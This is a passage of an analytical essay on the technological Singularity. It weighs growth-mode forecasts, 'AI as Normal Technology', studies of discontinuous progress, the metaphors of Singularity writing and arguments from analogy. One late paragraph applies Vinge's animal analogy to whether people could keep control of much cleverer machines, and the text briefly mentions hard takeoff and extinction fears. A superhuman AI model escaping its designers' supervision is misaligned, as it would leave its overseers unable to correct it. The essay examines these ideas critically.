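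The data are also rough. The hunting mode covers two million years and depends on a handful of population estimates. De Long had also multiplied recent output by four to allow for improvements in the quality of goods since 1800. One reader of a draft expressed alarm in *Re: Singulatarian in Spite of Myself?*, a mailing-list message of March 2000, at finding such a subjective factor in the series. A factor of four is two doublings, which matters when the forecast date depends on counting fewer than ten.

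Hanson's estimates changed over time. In *Long-Run Growth Trends*, a message of June 1998, he put the next doubling time at between one month and four years. In his version of December 2000, the record "weakly suggests" a doubling time measured in days. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, thinks it undisputed that growth has been dramatically faster since the Industrial Revolution than before. But in *A note on historical economic growth* he points out that this could reflect continuous acceleration rather than a new mode, in which case there would be no separate jumps to count.

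Hanson's precedents are mainly relevant to the speed of change. The people who took up farming and built factories had the same kind of brain as their ancestors, so these two transitions are little guide to what happens when another kind of mind takes over. The growth of brains did involve a change in the kind of mind, but Hanson found it the hardest transition to compare with the others.

### A Singularity that has already happened

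The statistician Cosma Shalizi also treats industrialisation as a precedent but draws almost the opposite lesson. In a blog post, *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone* (2010), he argued that the Singularity was the Industrial Revolution and that it was over by the end of 1918. He found every feature that Singularity writers expect in the history of the long nineteenth century: technology grew exponentially and in ways that long-range forecasts failed to predict; human life, thought and society changed profoundly; and old limits of distance and time disappeared.

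Shalizi also found an equivalent of the superhuman machine in markets and modern bureaucracies, which process information on a scale no person can match, keep drawing in more of the world, and can be indifferent to the people who operate them. He called the idea a "semi-crank pet notion", but it helps test the definition of the Singularity. If the word means only that human affairs could not continue as people knew them, as in Ulam's sentence about von Neumann, the years from 1800 to 1918 seem to qualify.

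Markets and bureaucracies do not meet Vinge's or Good's definition. Shalizi wrote that they are not intelligent in the way people are. A market cannot design a better market, and both depend on people to make their decisions. His comparison therefore leaves out the feature that Vinge considered essential. It does show that people can live through an unforeseeable and disorienting change and still run their own affairs afterward, though often badly.

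Shalizi has since changed the dates. In *AI as Social Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026, he and the political scientist Henry Farrell write that the Singularity began two centuries ago and that AI is another stage of a "Long Industrial Revolution". This makes AI part of the same event as the factory and the census.

Farrell and Shalizi base the comparison on how these systems simplify the world. A price condenses everything that went into making a product into one number, so a buyer doesn't need to know the rest. An official form reduces a person's life to a few categories. A large language model, they argue, is a similar summary of an enormous body of human writing, and its users are indirectly dealing with the people who wrote it. They think AI could become as important as markets or bureaucracies. Despite these precedents, they share much of Vinge's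 pessimism about forecasting. They consider AI's consequences impossible to predict, and ask social scientists to study them as they happen.

### AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the fullest case for ordinary precedents in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, and they expect AI to transform the economy too. They expect its largest effects to take decades, and they reject the idea of AI as something like a separate species that will escape human control.

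"AI as Normal Technology" separates four stages that forecasts often treat as one. Invention produces new methods, such as the large language model. Innovation turns a method into a product, such as an editor that helps people write code. Adoption is a person's or firm's decision to use the product, and diffusion is the spread of its use through society. Each stage has its own speed limits, so the economy can change slowly even when inventions come quickly.

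The main example in "AI as Normal Technology" is electric power. The paper cites the economic historian Paul David, who found that electric dynamos had little effect on productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station. Factory owners had good reason to hesitate, because electrification did not at first make their factories much more efficient. The large gains came when owners rebuilt the factories around production lines. They also had to give workers more autonomy and change how they hired and trained them, which they could learn to do only by trial and error across many industries.

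Narayanan and Kapoor find similar delays in AI. They compiled about 50 uses of machine learning to predict how individuals will behave or fare, such as whether someone will commit a crime. Most used simple statistical techniques that were decades old. Newer methods are harder to check, and mistakes in these areas can do serious harm. One company's tool for detecting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, looked accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it partly relied on doctors who had already spotted the illness.

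Safety also slows learning. AlphaZero taught itself chess in hours because it could play and lose millions of games without harming anyone. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better driving let companies collect better data, but this took more than twenty years because companies could not let their cars crash as often as AlphaZero lost.

The two authors' case is strong because it doesn't require AI progress to stall. They accept that AI capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, and they say their argument holds even if research on methods becomes arbitrarily fast. A better design does not remove the limits that lie outside the machine. A drug still has to go through trials, and a firm still has to reorganise. Much of what an organisation knows was never written down, so a model cannot learn it from text.

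This view leads Narayanan and Kapoor to predict that AI will continue to spread slowly wherever mistakes have serious consequences. They expect AI to automate different parts of the economy at different times, and people to move to the tasks that remain. A growing share of jobs will consist of specifying and supervising what AI systems do. AI's role in AI research will grow gradually, without a single moment at which machines start to improve themselves. Their boldest predictions are that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They think chance limits how well anyone can do either, and that people are already close to the limit.

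The essay gives no probabilities and does not cover the distant future. According to the essay, someone at the start of the Industrial Revolution could usefully have thought about an industrial world but could not have predicted electricity or computers.

### Adoption and the dispute over speed

Adoption figures depend on what one counts. A survey found that 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, less than two years after ChatGPT appeared. Personal computers had reached only 20% after three years. But Narayanan and Kapoor note that most people used AI rarely, so it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Buying a personal computer also showed more commitment than using a free chatbot, because it cost much more.

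*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, published in September 2025, returns to the question of how quickly people adopt AI. People who believe adoption is rapid often point out that ChatGPT gained its first 100 million users in about two months. A year later it had apparently reached only 200 million. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of its users used them on any given day. A survey by the American Medical Association found that most doctors used AI, but this included routine jobs such as transcribing notes. The share who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11% to 12% between 2023 and 2024.

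All these figures come from 2025 or earlier, when products were still changing quickly, so they cover only the first few years of diffusion. Electricity's first few years would not have shown how far it would spread either. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that new capabilities now reach users as soon as a company releases them, whereas earlier users had to wait for cheaper computers or faster connections. They think this has probably made diffusion slightly faster and makes adoption feel much faster than it is.

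*AI is not normal technology* (2026) accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first, but denies that this makes AI continuous with past technologies. A new kind of thing can start as slowly as an old one. The electrical example also has a difficulty. The forty-year delay came from the time people needed to redesign factories, and a sufficiently capable AI system might help with that kind of work, which a dynamo could not. Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that no amount of ability shortens a year-long clinical trial or changes a law.

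Their evidence is weakest against the software loop that Good and the later modellers described, because that loop can run inside a few companies. Only AI laboratories need to adopt AI for it to work, and Anthropic's engineers did so within about two years. Meanwhile, hospitals and law firms could still be testing the previous generation of models. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that improvement inside a laboratory matters little until somebody deploys the result, since AI's benefits and harms occur in the outside world. Their reply holds only if a much more capable system would have to wait for permission to act there.

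In the guide, the two authors say these outside limits would keep self-improving AI from leading to superintelligence. A footnote adds that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. They also expect that if they are wrong, they will be entirely wrong. *AI 2027* presents a scenario of very rapid progress. When its writers asked the two what the world would look like in 2027, they answered that it would look much like 2025.

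### How often technologies jump

Narayanan and Kapoor allow that AI methods may improve suddenly. AI Impacts, the project that reconstructed Kurzweil's calculation, has studied how often other technologies have done so. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports the project's search through 37 technological trends, or 38 according to its summary.

The researchers measured each jump in years of earlier progress. They extended the past trend, as a straight line or an exponential, and calculated how many more years it would have taken to reach the new record. If the record height for buildings has been rising by a metre a year and a new building stands 120 metres above the trend, the jump is 120 years. Grace called a jump large if it exceeded a hundred years, and robust if she judged it clearly outside any plausible continuation of the trend.

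Ten events qualified as both. Four were Atlantic crossings: the telegraph cables of 1858 and 1866, the first non-stop flight in 1919, and the first intercontinental missile in 1957. Nuclear weapons and a ceramic superconductor discovered in the 1980s came from new physics. The others were the Pyramid of Djoser in Egypt, the giant steamship *Great Eastern*, the George Washington Bridge in New York, and the Paris Gun, which Germany used to shell Paris in the First World War.

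Some of these jumps came from steady progress. Aeroplanes had been getting faster for years, but they could not hold the record for crossing the Atlantic until they could fly about 1,600 miles. By then they were about four times as fast as the best ocean liners. Anyone tracking the speed and range of aeroplanes could have predicted this. Nuclear weapons were more of a surprise. Over about a thousand years, the power of explosives relative to TNT had risen from about 0.5 to 2, and the first nuclear weapons reached about 4,500.

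The *Great Eastern* is an odd case because the size of its jump depends on the curve used to measure it. Measured against a straight line or an exponential, the ship was about 400 years ahead of its time. But the size of British warships had been growing more like a hyperbola, which would have reached infinity in the late 1860s. Against that curve, the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years early. The hyperbolic growth did not continue, and by many measures forty years passed before anyone built a larger ship.

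Famous inventions often produced no robust jump, and the researchers found none from penicillin or the printing press. Progress in computer chess was very smooth, and AlexNet, a 2012 program that made an important advance in labelling images, was only a few years ahead of its trend. Large jumps were more common in single features of products, such as the size of a ship, than in other measures, with an average of two per trend compared with 0.3.

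Grace reports that 32% of the trends had at least one large, robust jump. Grace treats this figure as, at best, an upper limit on the base rate for ordinary trends, because the project had looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps and had even offered rewards for suggestions.

The estimated chance of a large jump also depends on whether it is calculated per year or per record. Large jumps occurred at a rate of about 0.1% per trend per year, which implies a chance of about 1% in a decade. They also made up 1.4% of all new data points, which implies a chance of about 25% in a decade if a field sets twenty records in that time. Counting by years probably underestimates the chance for AI, where progress is fast, but counting by records may overestimate it, since neither of the two AI trends in the study had a substantial jump.

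A low rate of jumps would be evidence against a sudden leap in ability, but not against a rapid transition. A software explosion requires only that each doubling come a little sooner than the last, so no single improvement has to be far above the trend. A change in the rate of progress is closer to what Hanson and the Intelligence Explosion school have in mind. Grace counted fairly sharp changes of this kind in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those at least one change coincided with a jump. She described this as a quick observation that needed checking.

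## Why the writing was metaphorical

Grace could say how far the *Great Eastern* stood above the trend for ships because a ship's size is measurable. The best-known passages about the Singularity rarely describe anything measurable. Their writers describe ruptures, eruptions and awakenings, so a reader who wants to check the forecast must first work out what would count as such an event. But the same writers also made plain claims with dates, often on the same page.

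### Plain claims and figures of speech

Three texts for general readers show the mixture. *The Six Epochs*, the first chapter of Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), outlines his whole argument. The Australian novelist and critic Damien Broderick, one of the commentators of 1998, published *The Spike* in 1997 and revised it for American readers in 2001. The bookseller ValoreBooks reproduces its opening. *Waiting for the Rapture* is Glenn Zorpette's introduction to the June 2008 special issue of the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum.

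| | Claims that someone could check | Figures of speech |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, 2005 | Brain scans double in resolution every year. By 2010, supercomputers are powerful enough to imitate human intelligence. | Change will seem to "rupture the fabric of human history". The universe wakes up. |
| Broderick, 2001 | The curve of progress turns steeply upward between 2030 and 2100. | The future looks like "a rushing black wall". |
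| IEEE Spectrum, 2008 | Machines design better successors within days or weeks instead of years or decades. | A "technoindustrial rampage" sucks people past the event horizon. |

Zorpette was a sceptic summarising what believers expect, and his figures are the most extreme of the three. Broderick's claim is only partly testable, because he gives dates but doesn't name a quantity that has to rise. His earliest date was 2020 in 1998, but it is 2030 in the American edition.

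Some of Kurzweil's sentences contain numbers but have no clear meaning. He imagines scientists who are a million times more intelligent than today's and work a million times as fast, and concludes that they would make a century of progress in an hour. A million hours is about 114 years, so the speed alone accounts for the whole century. The millionfold gain in intelligence doesn't enter the calculation, and Kurzweil gives no unit for measuring it.

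### Two places in a black hole

In his 1998 replies, Vinge explained that he had taken the word "singularity" from general relativity, and he supposed that physicists had taken it from mathematics. He wanted to suggest a place where a smooth, simple model fails and a more complicated description is needed, not one where anything becomes infinite. Another commentator, Peter McCluskey, complained that the word's mathematical associations led people with apocalyptic leanings to expect a single sudden step, and he suggested "the transcendence" instead. Vinge agreed that the hint of infinity was probably the term's "greatest weakness". He liked McCluskey's alternative but noted that people sometimes connect it with religion.

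A model can fail in this way without anything strange happening in the world. The physicist Richard Jones gives an example in *On Singularities, mathematical and metaphorical*, a post on his blog Soft Machines. Sam Edwards, who founded Jones's branch of physics, treated a polymer, a long chain molecule, as a thread that wiggles at every scale. His theory works very well at scales larger than an atom. It also produces infinities, because it assumes wiggles smaller than an atom, which a real chain, being made of atoms, does not have. The infinities mark the scale at which a different theory is needed. Physicists know what that theory is for polymers, but not for the centre of a black hole.

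Vinge's metaphor therefore supports a weaker claim than many readers took from it, because someone may still find a more complicated model to replace a simple one that fails. He based his case for unknowability on the limits of human minds, and the comparison with physics does not strengthen it. The comparison is also loose, because physicists find a singularity where their equations give an infinite value, and Vinge had no equation that broke down between 2005 and 2030. He took his dates from a steady hardware trend, which continues through those years without a break.

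The event horizon surrounds the centre of the black hole and marks the boundary within which no light can escape. The theory of gravity works there and the forces are finite, but nobody outside can see in. Vinge's 1983 line about knotted space-time refers to the centre, while his wall across the future is more like the horizon. The first image suggests that forecasters have the wrong model, and the second that they may have a good model but no observations.

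Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, answered Kelly's charge that the Singularity is always near by comparing it to a black hole's event horizon. He wrote that the metaphor had never referred to a point of infinity. He added that information might leak out of a black hole in the faint radiation it gives off, so seeing past the horizon is difficult but perhaps not impossible, and that people can reason about what lies inside in any case. This fits his own writing, which describes life after 2045 at length. But a year earlier he had introduced the word "singularity" with a graph of 1/x, which grows without limit as x approaches zero, before adding that the growth rates he projected stay finite.

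Kurzweil also used the black hole to describe influence rather than visibility. He wrote that the coming Singularity is already transforming every human institution, just as a black hole disturbs matter falling towards it. Taken literally, this means that an event in the 2040s is changing the world of 2005. He presumably meant that the same trend is behind both the present changes and the later ones. The image presents the Singularity as a force pulling people in, which makes it seem inevitable.

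### Explosions, spikes, awakenings and takeoffs

In Good's "intelligence explosion," growth happens because each machine designs a better one. Real explosions destroy things and stop when the fuel runs out, but his argument does not depend on either. Kurzweil uses "explosion" for steady exponential growth whose effects become obvious only late. In his example, a man leaves on holiday when lily pads, which double every few days, cover less than 1% of his lake. Seven doublings later they cover all of it and his fish are dead, though the growth rate never changed. Kurzweil makes the same point about the early internet in his reply to Kelly. When it grew from 10,000 computers to 80,000, only a few thousand scientists cared. Ten years later it grew from 10 million to 80 million and changed ordinary life, though the two stretches of the curve look identical on a logarithmic chart.

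"Explosive" in this sense describes how growth affects people, and it applies to any exponential growth that continues long enough, whether or not machines ever design their successors.

Broderick took his metaphor, the spike, from the shape of a graph. He writes that the curve of progress "quickly roars straight up", but he also explains that each doubling takes the same amount of time, which makes the curve an ordinary exponential that never becomes vertical. A spike on most charts also comes back down, which he did not mean to suggest. He told an interviewer in Locus' *Damien Broderick* (2005) that he had coined the term because "Singularity" seemed clunky, while "Spike" was short and visual, "with an edgier feel".

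The image of waking up suggests that a mind was already there, asleep, and that it becomes conscious all at once. Vinge used it carefully. He put "awake" in quotation marks in the abstract of his NASA essay, *The coming technological Singularity* (1993), and in the text he wrote only that it may *seem* as if people's artifacts had suddenly wakened. Kurzweil calls the last of his six epochs "The Universe Wakes Up", but the paragraph under that heading describes engineering, with intelligence spreading outward from Earth and rearranging matter and energy to compute as efficiently as possible. Other people were less careful. A press release for the 2008 issue, reprinted by Nanowerk (2008), begins with the idea that a machine will one day "blink into consciousness", then calls this wishful thinking.

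Critics who took the image literally then argued about consciousness. In IEEE Spectrum's *The Consciousness Conundrum*, the science journalist John Horgan argued that the tissue behind consciousness is far too complex to replicate in a computer soon. This is a problem for Kurzweil, who expected to get his software by copying the brain, and for anyone who hopes to move their mind into a machine. It is not a problem for Good's argument, because a machine could be very good at designing machines without being conscious.

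"Takeoff" is the easiest of these metaphors to put literally. Gizmodo quotes Vinge's essay for the 2008 issue, in which a hard takeoff begins when a research team's experiment finally works, and the result transforms the world within hours. Vinge based this possibility partly on the Slammer worm, a malicious program that had spread across the internet in minutes. A soft takeoff, in Hanson's summary of Vinge, would take about a century. Both terms stand for a length of time, so a writer could give the number instead. "Takeoff" also suggests a pilot and a planned destination, and Vinge's hard takeoff has neither.

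### Whether the subject required figures

If people cannot understand superhuman minds, as Vinge believed, then nobody has literal words for them, and writers must borrow words from other subjects. For novelists, one useful approach, according to SF Encyclopedia, is to give a story set after the Singularity an untypical central character with whom today's readers can sympathise. Vinge avoided the problem in his 1986 novel *Marooned in Realtime*. As Stephens (2015) describes the plot in *The Technological Singularity*, a handful of people come out of suspended animation to find the Earth empty, and they never learn what happened to everyone else.

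One of Vinge's characters nevertheless defines the Singularity in plain words, as "a place where extrapolation breaks down and new models must be applied". That is clearer than the black hole in his *Omni* article three years earlier. Most of the metaphors describe the approach to the transition, when ordinary people would still be around to measure it. "Explosion", "spike" and "takeoff" describe what causes the change and how fast it happens. Literal words exist for both, and might be lacking only for the inner life of the new minds.

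Some of Vinge's contemporaries used very few figures of speech. In 1998, the year of the exchange, Bostrom published a paper on how long it would take to reach superintelligence. He estimated the computing power of the human brain, asked when hardware would match it, and considered how researchers might find the software. Kurzweil reached 2029 by nearly the same argument, but Bostrom made it without the metaphors of a rupture or a horizon. In a paper on growth modes, revised in 2000, Hanson forecast an outcome as strange as anything in Kurzweil, but he described it literally, as an economy that doubles every week or two.

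Neither man had better data about superhuman machines than Vinge did, because there was none. Each picked a quantity he could estimate and confined his forecast to it. This suggests that the lack of data was only part of the reason writers used metaphor. In 1998 Vinge tried to state a law that would rule out the Singularity. He called it Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law, and it held that the effectiveness of software grows only with the logarithm of the power of the hardware. If that were true, every tenfold improvement in hardware would add the same fixed amount to what software can do, and progress would be slow. Vinge admitted that the law was a "bungle", because he could not define "effectiveness" as a quantity.

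The table shows the same gap. The claims about hardware have numbers, and the figures of speech appear where Kurzweil turns to intelligence or to history as a whole. In the same set of replies, Vinge avoided this problem by naming signs that people could watch for without a unit of intelligence. If programmers kept treating system-building as deterministic engineering, he would bet on Murphy's Counterpoint. If the most powerful systems came to depend on biological, partly unpredictable methods, the Singularity was probably on its way. Persistent unemployment caused by technology would be another sign that it was coming.

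### Novels, magazines and popular books

Vinge and Broderick wrote science fiction, and Broderick was proud of the connection. He told *Locus* that the striking thing about the Singularity was that it came out of a science-fiction writer's head. Broderick's *Terrible Angels* (2012) traces the accelerating curve to science-fiction magazines of 1952 and 1961. Stephens finds that later novelists, such as Charles Stross and Cory Doctorow, treat the Singularity as an "elastic metaphor" for exploring the hopes and fears of their own time, a purpose that a vague word serves better than a precise one.

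Kurzweil borrowed from fiction, although he was not a novelist. His first chapter ends with a conversation between himself, Charles Darwin, the psychologist Timothy Leary, a woman from 2004 and a machine from 2048. When the woman asks how she will recognise the Singularity, Kurzweil tells her to expect a million e-mails in her inbox.

The best evidence that genre mattered comes from writers who changed their style for different audiences. The appendix to *The Singularity Is Near* has the same author, subject and data as the first chapter, but it derives Kurzweil's growth curves from stated assumptions in ordinary algebra. Vinge's 1998 replies, addressed to people who already knew the argument, are much plainer than his *Omni* piece for a mass readership. If the subject or the lack of data had forced these men to use metaphor, the appendix and the replies should have been metaphorical too.

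Genre only partly explains the use of metaphor. The novel *Marooned in Realtime* has the plain definition, while Good introduced his "explosion" in a technical essay. Popular writers also need readers to take an outlandish idea seriously, and imagery can help with this apart from entertaining them. The philosopher Alfred Nordmann objected to this technique in *Singular Simplicity* (2008), his contribution to the IEEE Spectrum issue. He described a story so bold that it pushes aside the reader's disbelief, and in his view the drama makes up for missing evidence.

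### The religious reading

The novelist Ken MacLeod called the Singularity "the rapture for nerds", referring to some Christians' belief that Jesus will take the faithful to heaven. Horgan quoted him in the IEEE Spectrum issue and concluded that the Singularity was "a religious rather than a scientific vision". Zorpette wrote of the singularitarians' "creed" and linked it to the old wish to escape death.

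In his comment on Vinge, Brin placed the Singularity in a tradition of "techno-transcendentalism", the hope of reaching a higher state through knowledge and skill instead of prayer. Marxists and Freudians expected it from their theories of society and the mind, and eugenicists from better breeding. In the 1950s people expected it from nuclear power too cheap to meter, and later from space colonies and encryption. Brin noticed that such movements often despise existing society and look for salvation outside it. His list also works as a reference class of technologies and theories that bright people expected to transform human existence, and the earlier ones mostly disappointed them.

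Others have compared the ideas themselves with religious ones. Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, argued in his 2010 book *Apocalyptic AI* that popular works on robotics and AI repeat the pattern of Jewish and Christian apocalypses, in which a new world replaces a corrupt one and the people who enter it receive better bodies. Jones thinks the metaphor owes a great deal to religious predecessors. Stephens describes one of them, the Jesuit palaeontologist Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, who expected human intelligence to evolve towards an "Omega Point" resembling the mind of God and then to spread into the cosmos. Kurzweil's six epochs closely parallel this idea. Kurzweil promises that people will live as long as they want, calls someone who has understood the Singularity a "singularitarian", and describes the spread of intelligence through the universe as its "ultimate destiny".

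*Historicism, Science Fiction, and the Singularity*, a philosophical paper, explains why readers find such passages hard to classify. The philosopher Karl Popper distinguished technological prediction, which can guide people who want to build something, from prophecy, which announces where history is going whatever anyone does. According to the paper, talk of the Singularity falls between the two because writers present it both as a product of human ingenuity and as a consequence of the permanent limits of human reason. Kurzweil's date for the Turing test counts as prediction, since it depends on stated trends in hardware and software, while the destiny he describes for the universe is prophecy. *About the "Singularity"* (2013), a post on the blog of the literary magazine The Kenyon Review, goes further and argues that asking whether Kurzweil's idea is accurate misunderstands the purpose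 of prophecy, which is to show what prophets think about human beings. That reading is generous, but Kurzweil gave dates and plainly wanted people to check them.

The resemblance to heaven is weaker in other writers' predictions. Vinge thought extinction was one possible outcome, and Hanson predicted wages too low to live on. A reader of Farrell's newsletter, Programmable Mutter, objected that talk of a nerds' rapture misses Vinge's main idea of a change in the nature of minds so deep that people on either side of it could not communicate.

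Even a close resemblance does not settle whether the forecast is true. People can reach a correct belief for bad reasons, and whether a machine succeeds in designing a better one does not depend on what its builders hoped for. The origin of a belief still matters, because if someone would have believed in the Singularity whatever the evidence, their confidence gives others no reason to believe in it, and only their arguments are worth examining. For example, after warning about transcendental dreams, Brin added that he thought a singularity highly likely because the alternative was "simply too awful to accept", which is only a reason to hope for one.

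Vinge was more alert to the danger of wishful thinking than most of his critics knew. He suspected that he had come to the subject because he hoped logic and technology would lead to conclusions that met some inner need, and he thought any thinker who denied having such a bias was deceiving himself. When Yudkowsky argued that the Singularity was both good and nearly inevitable, Vinge felt strongly drawn to agree. But he pointed out that many successful ideologies had persuaded people with the same two claims, whether or not they were true. Since such claims are sometimes true, he recommended watching events and comparing them with the scenarios.

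A different criticism, made in a 2020 Current Affairs essay, is that later writers have protected the idea from evidence. The essay compares their reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a small chance of God's existence makes belief worthwhile. As the essay describes it, even a tiny chance that superintelligence will kill everyone outweighs every other problem, so the quality of the evidence hardly matters, and "what begins in rationalism ends in faith." This is a fair complaint against anyone who does argue from tiny probabilities, but it doesn't apply to Good, Vinge and Kurzweil, who all thought the event more likely than not and gave dates by which they could be proved wrong.

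### The old figures after the measurements arrived

A lack of data does not seem to be the only reason writers in 2000 used metaphors. By the mid-2020s there were AI systems to study and many measurements of what they could do, yet some writing was still metaphorical. Altman opened his 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity* with the sentence "We are past the event horizon", and added that the takeoff had started. In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* did use plain language, and gave numbers for merged code and research decisions.

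Vinge and Kurzweil used the event horizon to describe people outside who cannot see in, whereas Altman places everyone inside, where nothing can come back out. The image suits his title, since a traveller who fell into a very large black hole would notice nothing special at the boundary. But it also implies that nobody can turn back, and companies and governments can still decide not to train a larger model. Altman would need an argument for why they won't, beyond the comparison to a black hole.

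Words from physics and mathematics have kept this authority through several changes of meaning. Kurzweil wrote that von Neumann was the first person to speak of a singularity rupturing the fabric of human history, but Ulam's sentence about von Neumann mentions neither a rupture nor a fabric. Kurzweil also credited von Neumann with seeing that progress is exponential, when Ulam had written only that it was accelerating. A 2006 Los Angeles Times review, *Futurist Sees Machines, Humans Merging in 2045*, noted that Kurzweil admitted nothing in society would become infinite and still considered the metaphor appropriate. All this could have happened without anyone intending to mislead. Vinge had a coherent meaning in mind and regretted the false one, but once the word was famous, later writers could use it without doing either.

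Many of the newer metaphors for AI come from magic. In his essay, written shortly after Vinge's death in 2024, Farrell quotes the journalist Ezra Klein, who finds the best metaphors for AI in fantasy novels and occult texts, since programmers type strings of symbols without knowing what will answer. Farrell sorts such language into two systems. In one, AI is a god or demon with reasons and goals, which clever people might bind with game theory. In the other, AI belongs with the monsters of the horror writer H. P. Lovecraft, which shatter human understanding, and some enthusiasts think people should welcome it. Farrell considers both systems badly misleading, because AI seems to him neither a creature with a will nor chaos. He thinks only equally vivid images could replace the bad ones, so he does not call for plain prose, but he admits that he has no such images to offer.

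Klein's programmers work directly with the system and still use the language of spells, because they cannot explain how it works. This partly supports the idea that the subject forces writers to use metaphor, but the cause is the machines' opacity, which would remain even if they never became superhuman. A lack of measurements explains even less, since Altman and Anthropic have written so differently with similar information available. Audience explains more than either, in both 2005 and 2025. An essay for the public and a report full of company statistics serve different purposes, and Kurzweil pursued both in one book. Religion probably influenced which themes writers such as Kurzweil dwelt on, especially death and destiny, but it cannot explain the metaphors of horizons and takeoffs. Those lasted because they sounded exact and writers could use them without saying what they measured.

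## What an analogy can and cannot support

Some comparisons in Singularity writing were meant as arguments. When Vinge tried to explain in 1993 why smarter minds would speed up progress so much, he wrote that the best analogy he could see was "to the evolutionary past". Whether this should persuade anyone depends on when one similarity between two cases is evidence of another.

### When a likeness is evidence

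The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives the basic form of an argument by analogy. A known case, the source, resembles a new case, the target, in some respects. The source has a further feature, so the target may have it too. In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid used such an argument to suggest that other planets might have inhabitants, because they orbit the sun and turn on an axis like Earth, and several have moons.

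In 1966, the philosopher of science Mary Hesse distinguished two kinds of relation in such an argument. She wrote the two cases in side-by-side columns and called the likenesses between them horizontal relations. Vertical relations connect the features within one column, and Hesse required them to be causal, as when sunlight helps keep Earth's plants alive. By her standard, the moons in Reid's argument don't strengthen it unless having a moon helps a planet support life.

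Additional similarities can weaken an argument from analogy. For example, microbes live in frozen lakes in Antarctica, so simple life might exist on Mars. Mars is freezing today and was probably warmer 3.5 billion years ago, so it is more like Antarctica now than it was then. But cold makes life harder, so the analogy is better evidence for life on ancient Mars than for life there now.

Hesse's rule excludes some good arguments. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with the electricity in his laboratory, such as a crooked path and the power to melt metals. Pointed metal attracted the laboratory electricity, so he predicted that it would also attract lightning. He knew of no causal connection between the twelve properties and attraction to pointed metal, only that they had always occurred together.

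Paul Bartha, the philosopher who wrote the encyclopedia entry, therefore allows other links, including correlations and mathematical proofs. His test requires anyone arguing from an analogy to state what links the known similarities to the further feature in the source. There must also be reason to think the same link could operate in the target, and no known difference that would block it.

One of his examples comes from geometry. Of all rectangles with the same perimeter, the square has the largest area, so perhaps the cube has the largest volume of all boxes with the same surface area. The link in the rectangle is that two lengths with a fixed sum have the largest product when they are equal. The areas of the three faces that meet at a corner of a box also have a fixed sum, and their product is the square of the volume. Three numbers with a fixed sum also have the largest product when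 they are equal, so the link carries over and the guess is right.

Outside mathematics, an argument can pass this test and still be wrong. Sound travels through air and ripples travel through water, so nineteenth-century physicists supposed that light waves also needed a medium, the ether. They could state the link and knew of nothing that ruled it out, but physicists gave up the ether after Einstein introduced relativity. Passing the test makes an idea worth investigating but does not establish how probable it is.

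The philosopher of science John Norton doubts that any general test can separate good analogies from bad ones. In *The Material Theory of Induction*, he argues that facts about the subject justify an inference, whatever its form. Galileo saw points of light on the moon ahead of the advancing sunlight. The rising sun lights mountaintops first on Earth, so he correctly concluded that the moon has mountains. Someone could use the same form of argument to conclude that the moon's sea-like depressions are seas, but they hold no water. The argument about mountains works because light and shadow behave the same way on the moon as on Earth.

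In *Norton's material theory of analogy*, Bartha (2020) calls this a minimalist model. He objects in the encyclopedia that it offers no useful guidance when the shared fact is unclear or is what the argument is supposed to establish. Arguments about superhuman minds usually have one of these problems. Bartha's test can still show which fact such an argument needs, even if nobody yet knows whether it is true.

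### Animals, humans and machines

In Vinge's analogy, machines are to humans as humans are to animals that adapt only as fast as natural selection. In the known case, humans adapt faster than animals because they can test variations in their heads instead of in the world. This saves time, because a thought takes seconds and a generation may take years. It also makes failure less dangerous, because people can discard a bad idea before it kills anyone.

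The link holds for machines wherever a simulation can replace the world. A simulated game of chess is a real game of chess, which is why AlphaZero could teach itself so quickly. It is weaker where someone has to check the simulation against the world. A machine that simulates the effects of a new drug a million times faster than a chemist can imagine them still relies on data from earlier experiments, and if its model of the body is wrong, it will reach the wrong answer faster.

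Human history also suggests that imagination alone was not enough for fast progress. People with modern brains lived as hunters for most of their existence, and Hanson estimates that their economy grew extremely slowly. Fast progress also required ways to store and share knowledge. This correction strengthens Vinge's argument, because machines can copy what they learn and start with much of what people have written down.

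Vinge's conclusion is nevertheless stronger than his analogy supports. Humans gained a new method when they began to test ideas in their heads, but the machines in his comparison use the same method faster. His own example of the fast dog was meant to show that speed does not put a mind in a higher class. The analogy gives some support to predictions of rapid progress in fields with reliable simulations. To show that machines will differ from people as radically as people differ from animals, Vinge would need to name an ability that machines will have and people lack.

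Vinge also used animals to argue about control. A machine of the kind Good described would not be humankind's tool, he wrote, any more than humans are the tools of "rabbits, robins, or chimpanzees". Humans are not the tools of rabbits partly because rabbits did not design them. That reason does not apply to the machines, which people would design. Rabbits are also not clever enough to supervise humans, and people may well be unable to supervise much cleverer machines for the same reason. Vinge's conclusion therefore depends on how much control the designers keep once they can no longer follow what the machine is doing.

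### The goldfish

Orban's *Remembering Vernor Vinge* reproduces a 2008 interview in which Vinge said he held more strongly than most people the view that nobody can see past the Singularity. He told his interviewer that a goldfish could not understand what the two of them were doing that afternoon. He then began to qualify the comparison for a transition that takes years.

The analogy depends on why the goldfish fails to understand the interview, and the most likely explanations lead to different conclusions about people.

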